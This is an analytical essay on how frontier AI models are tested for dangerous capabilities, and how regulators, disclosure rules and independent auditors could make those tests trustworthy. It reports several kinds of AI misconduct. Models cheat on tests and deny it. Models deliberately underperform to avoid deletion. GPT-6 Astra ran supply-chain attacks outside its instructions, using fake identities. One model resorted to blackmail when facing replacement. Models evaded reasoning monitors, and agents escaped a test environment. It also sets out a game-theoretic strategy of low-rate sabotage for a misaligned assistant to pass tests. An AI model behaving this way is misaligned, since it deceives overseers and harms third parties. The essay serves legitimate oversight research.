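A hurried test is most likely to miss something during elicitation, the testers' term for drawing out a model's full ability. A model may do badly because it refuses, lacks a tool or runs out of time. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has worked on elicitation since 2024, published a protocol for elicitation experiments in 2025. In 2026 it showed that raising the cap on how much computing a model may use during a test changes both the measured ability and how fast the leading models seem to be improving. A low score under a tight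 cap may therefore reflect the tester's budget.

Someone then has to decide what counts as too dangerous. OpenAI concluded that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" level for cyber capability after the model broke out of a web browser's protections and combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system. The company based this conclusion on its judgment of the model's combined feats rather than on a single score, and another company could have judged the same feats differently.

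The last step is to extrapolate from test results to real conditions, and often to future models. In their safety plans, developers generally look for precursor abilities, which are milder than the dangerous ones and should appear before them. This works only if the precursors do appear first, and early enough for someone to notice and stop. Barnett and Thiergart found no method that could establish either condition.

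Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish and defend their assumptions, that outside experts review them, and that development stop if the defence is inadequate. In the running example, this rule means holding back any model without a trustworthy test, which is right only if the harm from a dangerous release exceeds 90. Someone who expects less harm can accept everything Barnett and Thiergart say about tests and still reject the rule. They also think that developers should probably run the tests even when the assumptions are shaky, as long as nobody cites the results as proof of safety.

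### Breaking into a simulated network

AISI's tests of network attacks show what has improved since 2024. The institute builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for a model to attack. One, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network, and attacking it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

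AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It was still improving when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that by mid-May a later version had finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second range, which the earlier version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10.

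Ten attempts are too few to estimate a model's success rate precisely. A model that completes a task in 3 of 10 attempts might have a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so an increase from 3 to 6 successes could be luck. The regulator may not need a precise rate, because even at 30%, an attacker with ten independent tries would succeed at least once 97% of the time. Repeated tries help most against a victim who isn't watching, since an alert defender might respond to the first failed attempt and prevent the other nine.

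The Last Ones range had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. So AISI claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, and began building harder ranges.

The hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to build. It has separate corporate, management and research networks, with automated protection on its machines. Its builders planted no attack route, so a model has to find one they did not intend. This partly answers Barnett and Thiergart's worry that tests will miss threats, because the testers do not have to think of the attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 successes out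 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. A typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would manage this. Even one of the best-equipped testers in the world had the forecasting problem that Barnett and Thiergart described. The success rate went from zero to 100% between one OpenAI model and a successor. A pass-or-fail result can hide steady progress, but a regulator waiting for a few partial successes before demanding better safeguards would not have seen any.

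How far the result applies to real networks is less clear. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main differences. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The range had no security team, one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the network was small, with none of the cloud services most organisations use. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first.

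All of these made the attack easier than a real one would be. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's design, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The centre also says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

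Testers can make tests more realistic by using real products. Irregular, a security firm, has models attack current off-the-shelf software and hardware that has no deliberately planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found large gains on the firm's easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither Astra nor the model it was compared with solved any challenge in the top category.

Epoch AI, a research group, relays sceptics' observation that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that no catastrophe followed its launch. This is a fair reason not to treat a high score as a forecast of disaster. It is weaker evidence about whether the tests measure ability correctly, since the public versions of these models have safeguards that the testers remove. AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested by late 2025, although the time its experts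 needed had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations.

### Knowing biology and helping someone do it

In biology, the gap between a test score and real harm is wider because someone has to do the laboratory work. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025) that leading models outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not have done before.

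The exam measures capability, but for misuse, uplift matters more, meaning how much the model adds to the textbooks and search engines that people already have. A model with a higher exam score can provide less uplift than one with a lower score. For example, a model may know more than a professor, but if novices keep contaminating their samples, perhaps 5 in 100 will finish the task without it and 6 in 100 with it. A model that does worse in the exam might increase the success rate more if it is good at working out what went wrong from a novice's muddled description.

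O'Brien notes in *Evaluation Awareness* that uplift trials, in which access to the model is ideally assigned at random, rarely fit into the weeks before a release because they are slow and need human volunteers. They also have to be large when the task is difficult. Suppose 5% of novices succeed unaided and a model doubles this to 10%. A trial would need roughly 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A smaller trial could easily find no significant effect from a model that doubled the number of people able to do something dangerous. By the time a large trial produced results, the developer would probably have released a better model.

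The Future of Life Institute found that none of nine companies had run an uplift trial on its flagship models. That is thus less surprising than it looks, but it leaves a serious gap. AISI's network tests leave a similar gap because they measure what a model can do alone. For Zero Energy, AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

### When the model cheats

A model can also score well by breaking the rules of the test. It may search the internet for the answer or attack the scoring software instead of solving the task. Such a score overstates its ability at the task, which would produce false alarms.

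AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes an automated monitor that checks everything a model did during a cyber test for actions outside the rules. Every model tried to cheat in at least some tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These are minimum figures, because the monitor misses some cases. The rate did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which suggests that it depends heavily on how a developer trains its models.

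Asking models whether they cheated doesn't solve the problem, because they did not reliably admit it and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI also checks by hand, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a tool to search its old test records for cheating.

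Even when testers catch the cheating, they have to decide how to count it. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reports each model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Suppose a model attempts tasks of a certain length 100 times, with 40 honest successes, 20 cheats and 40 failures. Its success rate is 40% if the cheats count as failures, 60% if they count as successes, and 50% if the tester throws them out. Its time horizon is therefore shorter than these tasks under the first method, longer under the second and equal to them under the third. AISI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as one that cheating significantly affected. A law that limited time horizons would have to specify which method to use.

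### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Most of these tests measure what a model can do when instructed. A regulator worried about loss of control also needs to know how a model tends to behave when nobody has told it to do anything harmful. Two respectable tests of this tendency can produce opposite results.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI gave it a simulated security exercise and recorded how often it carried out supply-chain attacks on targets outside its instructions. These attacks tamper with software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. Astra created fake identities to deceive the software's developers. It still completed some attacks after AISI rewrote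 the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope.

OpenAI reached the opposite ranking in its own evaluations, finding Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In one comparison, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

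Both results may be accurate, because a model's tendencies depend on the situation and small details can matter. In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked for permission before it attacked and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. If the reply had been programmed to say no, the test might well have recorded a lower rate. But a careless company could easily give an AI agent the same vague answer, so the scenario is plausible. A regulator who saw only OpenAI's comparison would think that Astra was the safer model, the opposite of what AISI's comparison suggests.

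Critics have called other tests of this kind too contrived. In an Anthropic study, some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes one of the researchers describing how the team closed off a model's other options until the harmful one looked best. The researchers reply that they were open about this being a stress test, and that the model could always have accepted being replaced. Such a study can show that a tendency exists under pressure, but not how often the behavior occurs in ordinary use, which is needed to calculate expected harm.

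Testers also tend to look for failures they have already seen. AISI based its work on Astra partly on earlier incidents, and it considers detecting entirely new kinds of failure an urgent open problem. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Models that recognise a test

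The most awkward objection to behavioural testing is that a dangerous model could pass by recognising the test (evaluation awareness) and deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). A developer can also arrange for a model to underperform.

O'Brien gives the clearest rates, drawing on AISI tests that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Models can also learn a good deal from their surroundings. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in an isolated test environment had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators, and had reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

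The 80% figure doesn't show how often the model mistook real use for a test. A model that labelled everything a test would score 100%, but it couldn't behave differently in tests because it couldn't tell them from real use. Recognising a test also doesn't always lead a model to deceive the tester. In one 2025 experiment that O'Brien describes, OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test that came with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the right answers and then submitted enough wrong ones to fail. Claude 3.7 considered doing the same on a similar biology test, but decided that the whole thing was probably a test of its ethics and answered correctly.

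*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to analyse a hypothetical AI coding assistant that has an even chance of being misaligned, meaning that it wants to write insecure code. The company runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if it never writes insecure code during them. If it is released, customers will use it 10,000 times.

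If a misaligned assistant sabotages 1% of tasks at random, the tests will almost certainly catch it, so an assistant that passes has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being misaligned. Most ordinary testing relies on this reasoning.

If the assistant is misaligned and can tell tests from real work, it behaves well in all 1,000 tests but sabotages the customers' code. The tests then have zero sensitivity, so passing them leaves the chance of misalignment at 50%.

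If a misaligned assistant can't tell test tasks from customers' tasks, sabotage that would benefit it after release could also prevent its release. When it gains nothing from honest work, its best plan is to sabotage about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it will damage about 10 of the customers' 10,000 tasks. The test has a sensitivity of 0.63, and it also leads the misaligned assistants it misses to sabotage less. An assistant that passes still has a 27% chance of being misaligned, down from 50% before the test.

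Adding more tests doesn't always help. If real work often contains a clear sign that it isn't a test, a model could misbehave only after seeing that sign. A million tests without the sign would then reveal no more than a thousand. Making tests more like real use does help, but it is unclear whether testers will get better at this faster than models get better at telling the two apart.

Kovařík and colleagues warn against taking such simple models literally. For instance, the assistant in their model can't do harm that testers fail to recognise, but a real one might. They disagree with people who would rather wait for stronger evidence that AI systems scheme before redesigning tests to account for it, because successful scheming might go unnoticed for some time and remedies will take time to develop.

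A model can hide an ability but can't fake one unless it cheats, so a dangerous performance is evidence of ability even if the model knew it was being tested. This supports AISI's finding that the Astra models can break into a hardened network. It doesn't help much with the supply-chain attacks, where AISI names awareness of the simulation as the main limitation. The 29.2% figure is too low if Astra behaved better than usual because it suspected a test, and too high if it attacked because it thought no real person would suffer.

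The case for a mandate would survive a little evasion. In the running example, suppose some dangerous models recognise the test and always pass, while the test catches 80% of the rest. Sensitivity stays above 0.38 until slightly more than half of the dangerous models evade it. But nobody knows the real proportion that evade it, and that proportion is likely to rise as models improve.

Testers have few dependable countermeasures against sandbagging. Much of what they know about it comes from reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and this method is already less reliable than it was. OpenAI found that models of the Astra class could evade its monitors when told to, and AISI found that models often cheated without writing anything about it. O'Brien wants policymakers to keep the reasoning readable and also recommends giving outside testers access to a model's internal workings.

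### Measuring what the tests miss

Nobody has measured the sensitivity of a frontier safety evaluation, which is the share of dangerous models it flags. Published results show how models scored, but measuring sensitivity would require testing a set of models already known to be dangerous.

Researchers could make such a set by training some models to have a dangerous ability or tendency, mixing them with ordinary ones, and giving them all to testers who don't know which is which. AISI has used a similar exercise to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging. It also estimated how many cases of cheating its monitor missed by checking it against examples that people had identified by hand. A mandate would need the same kind of check on its evaluations.

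A handful of dangerous models would be too few to measure a test's sensitivity. If the test caught 4 out of 5, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%, and the lower values in that range would not justify the mandate in the running example. Catching 8 out of 10 would narrow the range to between 44% and 97%. An estimate accurate to within 10 percentage points would take about 60 dangerous models, and testers would have to repeat the work for each type of danger and probably for each new generation of models. Even then, the estimate would tend to be too high, because researchers can plant only the dangers they have thought of.

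Experience after release can reveal some of the dangerous abilities that tests missed, but only after someone has been harmed. It can't show how many flags were false alarms, because the models that the regulator holds back are never released. A less harmful way to find misses is to retest older models, already in public use, with the best current techniques and count the dangerous abilities that the original tests didn't detect.

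Until somebody does this work, a sensitivity above 0.38 is a reasonable guess for tests of whether a model can attack a network by itself, where testers can watch it succeed and keep raising the budget. There is no comparable basis for estimating the sensitivity of tests for uplift in biology, or for what a model will do when it doesn't detect a test. The EU requires state-of-the-art protocols, but even the best available protocol may miss most of the dangerous models.

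## Who designs the test and who reports the result

A regulator can act only on the results it sees, and under most existing rules those results come from the developer. The developer usually picks the test, decides how rigorously to test the model, and writes up the outcome. California can fine a developer for a false statement, but a developer can distort the regulator's view at each of these steps without stating anything false.

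### Choosing a test that persuades

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show how much the choice of test can influence a decision even when everyone reports honestly. In their example, a prosecutor wants to convict every defendant, and a judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The law requires the prosecutor to report whatever his investigation finds, but he decides whom to question and which forensic tests to order.

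If the investigation always uncovered the truth, the judge would convict 30 defendants in 100. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Of the 60 people implicated, 30 are guilty and 30 are innocent, so the judge faces even odds and convicts them all. The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions, but she can't do better by ignoring it.

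A developer that wants to release every model is in the prosecutor's position. Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the running example (10 for releasing a safe model, −50 for a dangerous one, 0 for holding back), but the chance of danger is 0.3 instead of 0.1. Releasing everything would yield 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8, so a regulator without a test result blocks every model. It will allow the release of a model that passes a test only if the chance that such a model is dangerous is one in six or less. Out of 100 models, the developer's best test therefore passes all 70 safe ones and 14 of the 30 dangerous ones (47%), because 14 of the 84 models that pass is exactly one in six.

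| Test | Safe models released, of 70 | Dangerous models released, of 30 | Total released, of 100 | Welfare per model before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer's best | 70 | 14 | 84 | 0 |
| Running example's (sensitivity 0.8, false alarm rate 0.1) | 63 | 6 | 69 | 3.3 |
| Perfect | 70 | 0 | 70 | 7 |

The developer's test never flags a safe model and catches more than half of the dangerous ones. But the 14 dangerous models it misses do exactly enough harm to cancel the benefit of the 70 safe ones, so the public is no better off than under a ban, and worse off once the cost of the test is included. The developer releases 84 models, 14 more than a perfect test would allow.

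At the original danger probability of 0.1, the regulator would release every model without a test, so the developer gains nothing from a pass and loses a release if a model is flagged. The developer instead does best with a test that reveals nothing, such as an exam that every model passes, or a hard task with so little computing time that no model can do the dangerous thing. The public then still gets 4 per model, minus the cost of the test, but misses the 3.1 that the running example's test would have added. Such a test may well comply with a law that lets developers write their own testing plans, as California's does.

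A developer can change the share of dangerous models that pass by choosing the pass mark, the number of attempts and the tools the model gets, though no real developer can tune that share to exactly 47%. Many developers also want to know the truth about their own models. The 84% is an upper limit, because Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other way of communicating gets the developer a better result on average than choosing the test and reporting the result honestly. Rules against misreporting are worth having, but they also make the developer's chosen test more persuasive, since the regulator can trust the reported result.

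One remedy is a stricter certification standard. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies sellers who don't know the quality of their goods and can pay for a test. When sellers choose the test, simple pass-or-fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. A planner who raises the standard for certification can improve buyers' information and reduce spending on tests.

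The running payoffs give a similar result. If the regulator released only models with at most a 5% chance of danger, the developer's best test would pass all 70 safe models but fewer than 4 of the 30 dangerous ones, and welfare would rise from 0 to about 5.2. The regulator would have to stick to this limit, even though officials would be tempted to release a model with a 10% chance of danger, which is worth releasing at these stakes. Officials could also set a stricter standard than the available tests can meet. A model that passes the running example's test still has almost a 9% chance of being dangerous, so the 5% standard would block every model and the public would lose the 3.3.

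A regulator can instead write the test itself, but the test may have a loophole. Suppose a rule requires a service to refuse at least 80% of dangerous biology requests and at least 80% of dangerous hacking requests. One model refuses all the biology requests but only 65% of the hacking requests, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A developer could pass without improving either model by sending each request to one of the two at random, because the service would then refuse an average of 82.5% of each kind.

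In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) show that a regulator that sees only a model's outputs can keep out every provider that breaks the rule, while keeping every provider that obeys it, only if any random mixture of failing models also fails. A checklist typically breaks this condition, because a model fails the list by failing any single item, and a mixture of models that fail different items can pass. The regulator can prevent this by rejecting every result that a mixture of failing models could produce, but it then turns away some providers that comply. The experiments in the paper involve fairness and misleading patterns in data, so how much mixing would matter for catastrophic risks is an open question.

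### Reporting only the best run

A developer that can't choose the test may still choose which run to report. If the danger probability is again 0.1 and the developer runs the test from the running example three times and reports the best result, the regulator sees a flag only if all three runs flag the model. Sensitivity falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51, and welfare before costs falls from 7.1 to 6.55. Welfare falls no further because the chance of wrongly flagging a safe model three times in a row is one in a thousand, so almost every safe model reaches the public.

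That comparison is too favorable to the developer. If the developer had reported all three runs, the regulator could have held back any model with two or more flags, and welfare would have been 8.23.

| Number of runs | Sensitivity when the developer reports only the best | Welfare when it reports only the best | Welfare when it reports all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 7.10 | 7.10 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 7.11 | 7.11 |
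| 3 | 0.51 | 6.55 | 8.23 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 5.64 | 8.63 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 4.54 | 8.95 |

With two runs, selective reporting does no harm, because at these stakes the regulator should release a model with one pass and one flag anyway. With more than two, additional runs improve the evidence if the developer reports them all and weaken it if the developer reports selectively. If extra runs are free, selective reporting makes the mandate no longer worth its cost of 1 per model at eight runs. These figures assume that errors are independent across runs. If a test misses a danger because nobody thought of the attack, it will miss it on every run, so repetition will help an honest developer less and selective reporting will harm the public less.

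Hidden reruns do more damage when models are riskier. If 30 of every 100 models are dangerous, reporting the best of three runs lets through almost all the safe models and nearly 15 of the dangerous ones, close to the result of the developer's ideal test. A model that passes then has a 17% chance of being dangerous, just over the limit of one in six, so a regulator that knew about the reruns would block it. If the regulator thought the test had been run only once, it would put the danger at 9% and allow the release, leaving the public slightly worse off than under a ban.

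A team can skew its results without meaning to deceive anyone. If a run goes badly, the team looks for a fault in the setup, usually finds one, and runs the test again. It looks less carefully for faults in the runs that went well.

Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a partial remedy from medicine. Major journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers entered it in a public registry before enrolling anyone, and drug companies must submit trial designs to the US Food and Drug Administration in advance. Enrolling patients is slow and hard to hide, but rerunning an AI test can take an afternoon and a few hundred dollars. An AI registry would therefore also have to record every run, perhaps through logs that the developer can't edit.

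Brundage and colleagues point out that when outside testers use non-public information, the developer can still substantially influence the timing and scope of their assessment and whether anyone publishes it. The contracts are written case by case, and the public rarely sees their terms.

### What silence means

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave a reason to think that firms will reveal even bad results without a law requiring it. Their argument assumes that a seller knows the quality of its product and can prove it at no cost. Suppose five developers have run the same test of their safeguards and scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. If none of them publishes, customers assume that each has the average score of 50. The developers with 90 and 70 then gain by publishing. Customers realise that the remaining three average 30, so the developer with 50 publishes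 too. That leaves an average of 20, so the developer with 30 publishes. Only the developer with 10 stays silent, and customers can infer that its score is the lowest.

Firms often stay silent when no law requires them to disclose their results. This weakens the argument that a regulator needs no disclosure rule because it can treat silence as the worst possible news. Where no law required it, hospitals did not publish risk-adjusted death rates and schools did not publish standardised test scores. Publishing has costs, so firms with middling results may not bother, and customers may not know how to interpret a score. Brundage and colleagues also accept that AI developers have legitimate reasons to keep many safety details confidential, which gives even a careful company an excuse not to publish.

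For frontier AI, the most serious gap in the argument is that a silent developer may not have tested. Suppose half of all developers run the running example's test, publish a pass and say nothing about a flag, while the other half don't test. Each model again has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Of 100 models, about 58 have no published result: 50 that were never tested and 8 or 9 that the test flagged. The average chance of danger among them is 15%, just under the one-in-six threshold for holding a model back, so the regulator should release them all, including the flagged ones, as it would have without any testing. Once more than about 56% of developers test, the average passes one in six and the regulator should hold back every model without a published pass, including many safe ones that nobody tested.

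A legal penalty for hiding bad news can make silence reassuring. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, model a company whose investors can sue if it conceals unfavourable information. The threat of a lawsuit leads the company to disclose less good news, because investors already take silence as a good sign. The paper still finds that a stricter legal environment may be an efficient way to get information to markets, particularly when the information is commercially sensitive. By analogy, if a state effectively enforced its requirement to report safety incidents, the public could take the absence of a report as a good sign.

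### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

Requiring developers to disclose every test result, so that they can't hide bad ones, can backfire by discouraging them from testing. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) showed in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* that a seller of ordinary products will test and disclose the results if disclosure is voluntary, but may not test if disclosure is compulsory.

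Suppose customers would pay $100 for a model they knew to be safe and nothing for a dangerous one. An untested model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, so they would pay $90 for it. After the running example's test, they would pay about $98 for a model that passed and $53 for one that was flagged. A model passes 83% of the time, so the average price after testing is still $90.

If the developer must disclose every result, testing therefore earns it nothing on average, and it still has to pay for the test, so it does better not to test. Customers can't treat its silence as a sign of a bad result, because a developer that obeys the law is silent only when it has no result to disclose.

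If disclosure is voluntary, a developer can test in private and publish only good results. As long as customers still pay $90 for a model without a published result, the developer gets $98 when its model passes and $90 when it doesn't, an average of about $96. Being able to hide a bad result therefore gives it a reason to test. Every developer has the same reason, so customers learn to suspect models without published results, and the price of those models falls toward $53. A developer then has to test just to get back to an average of $90.

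Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell apply this reasoning to dangerous products in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). A duty to disclose risks can discourage firms from finding out about them.

A duty to disclose doesn't always discourage testing if the regulator can block a release. When the probability that a model is dangerous is 0.3, the regulator blocks it unless it has been tested, so the developer tests even if it has to disclose everything. When the probability is 0.1, the regulator allows the release of an untested model, so a test can only hurt the developer. A duty to disclose therefore discourages testing mainly where release is the default, as it is under every rule now in force in Europe and the American states.

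Matthews and Postlewaite also ask whether buyers benefit from knowing a product's quality when they buy it. That question matters less for frontier AI, because many of the people a dangerous model could harm are not its buyers.

A duty to test undoes the harm that a duty to disclose does by itself, because developers can no longer choose to stay ignorant. But a developer that would rather not know the answer can still run a weak test that reveals nothing, or one whose sensitivity is below the 0.38 that a mandate needs to break even in the running example.

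The duty therefore needs a standard for the test and someone other than the developer to judge whether a test meets it. The EU has both, at least on paper. The laws of California and New York come closest to the case that worried Matthews and Postlewaite, because they let a developer decide how thoroughly to test. A company that tests more thoroughly finds more that it has to disclose.

### The auditors of Gujarat

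If developers can't judge their own models neutrally, a legislature might require them to hire someone who can. The best evidence on whether this works comes from a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court in 1996 ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. The plants in the study choose and pay private auditors, who visit three times a year to measure pollution and send their reports to the regulator.

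Auditors needed technical qualifications and a certificate that they had to renew every two years. They could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify them for false reports. Despite these safeguards, many auditors were evidently not taking the full set of measurements. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but the full set would have cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant.

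Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random for a new arrangement with four parts:

- A random draw decided which auditor a plant had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
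- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements.

At the plants that kept the old arrangement, auditors often reported pollution as lower than it was. They reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements found 59% above it. Auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants, while repeat measurements put only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

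Under the new arrangement, false reports of this kind fell by about 80%. Firms that audited plants in both groups at the same time reported higher readings where the new rules applied. So the improvement came from the same auditors telling the truth more often when lying no longer won them business, not from better auditors joining the scheme. They still reported too many readings just under the limit.

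The plants with the new arrangement also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant.) Most of the drop was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants that kept the old arrangement. When Duflo and colleagues cap the most extreme readings, it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

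The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the effect. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own, but that comparison wasn't randomised. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other. A plant can still shop for a lenient auditor unless auditors are assigned at random, and a well-paid auditor can still take the fee and invent the numbers unless someone repeats the measurements.

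Misreporting on this scale would greatly reduce the test's value in the running example. In Gujarat, auditors under the old arrangement reported about 65% of violations as passes. If AI testers left out the same share of flags at random, the test's value would fall from 3.1 to about 1.1, barely more than its cost of 1. Auditors under the new arrangement hid about 14% of violations, which would leave a value of about 2.7. Paying for independence would therefore add about 1.6 per model, more than the cost of testing.

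Nobody knows whether AI testers shade their results anywhere near this much. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other industries, and AI testing differs from Gujarat's audits in two important ways. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, so assigning them at random was practical, while few organisations can test a frontier model. Smokestack readings also follow a standard method, so a repeat measurement shows fairly clearly who was wrong, but there is no such method for testing what a model tends to do. Automated tests of ability may be easier to repeat than smokestack readings, as long as the developer provides the same version of the model with the same settings.

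### Auditors for frontier AI

Brundage and colleagues propose audits that check a developer's safety claims against non-public evidence, including training records, the model's internals and interviews with staff. They grade audits on four levels, by how much confidence each deserves. At the first, roughly the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors have access to more evidence and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to conduct such an audit.

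Several of Brundage and colleagues' recommendations address the problems in Gujarat. Auditors would choose the measures instead of confirming the company's own, disclose their financial ties, and wait before moving between audit work and the industry. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues only urge people to explore alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor.

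They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen American accounting firms since 2002. That precedent offers only limited reassurance, because the law that created the board still let companies choose and pay their auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform, including that law, that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

Advocates of independent testing also need funding. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. According to Fortune (2026), its funders include the AI Underwriting Company and current and former employees, though no executives, of frontier developers. None of this shows bias, but anyone writing a rule against financial ties would have to decide which of these ties count.

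An embedded assessment goes further, giving independent evaluators access like an employee's to a company's systems, staff and documents, usually by having them work in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first two. In March 2026, one person from METR, the non-profit tester, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

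An on-site evaluator can ask about unreported runs, which makes selective reporting harder, but access still depends on the host. At OpenAI, the evaluators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

By September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to host such evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive had committed to a continuing arrangement. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously and evaluators to publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information, but it could not remove findings just because it disliked them, and the evaluators would say whether the deletions affected their conclusions. Serious unresolved concerns would go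 to the company's board and, as the practice matures, to a government body.

These terms deal well with who reports the result but less well with who picks the evaluator, because a developer that invites an evaluator voluntarily can invite a different one next time. Evaluators who spend months among a company's staff may also come to share its views. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors closely involved with a client can't stay impartial. Their own results suggest that the right incentives can overcome much of this bias, but no one has yet offered embedded evaluators incentives like those used in Gujarat.

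Of the available options, licensing private verifiers has advanced furthest in legislation. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers who opt in. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five such bodies, whose certificates will help a company in court but won't shield it completely. The FRONTIER Act would make participation in such a scheme mandatory for the very largest developers.

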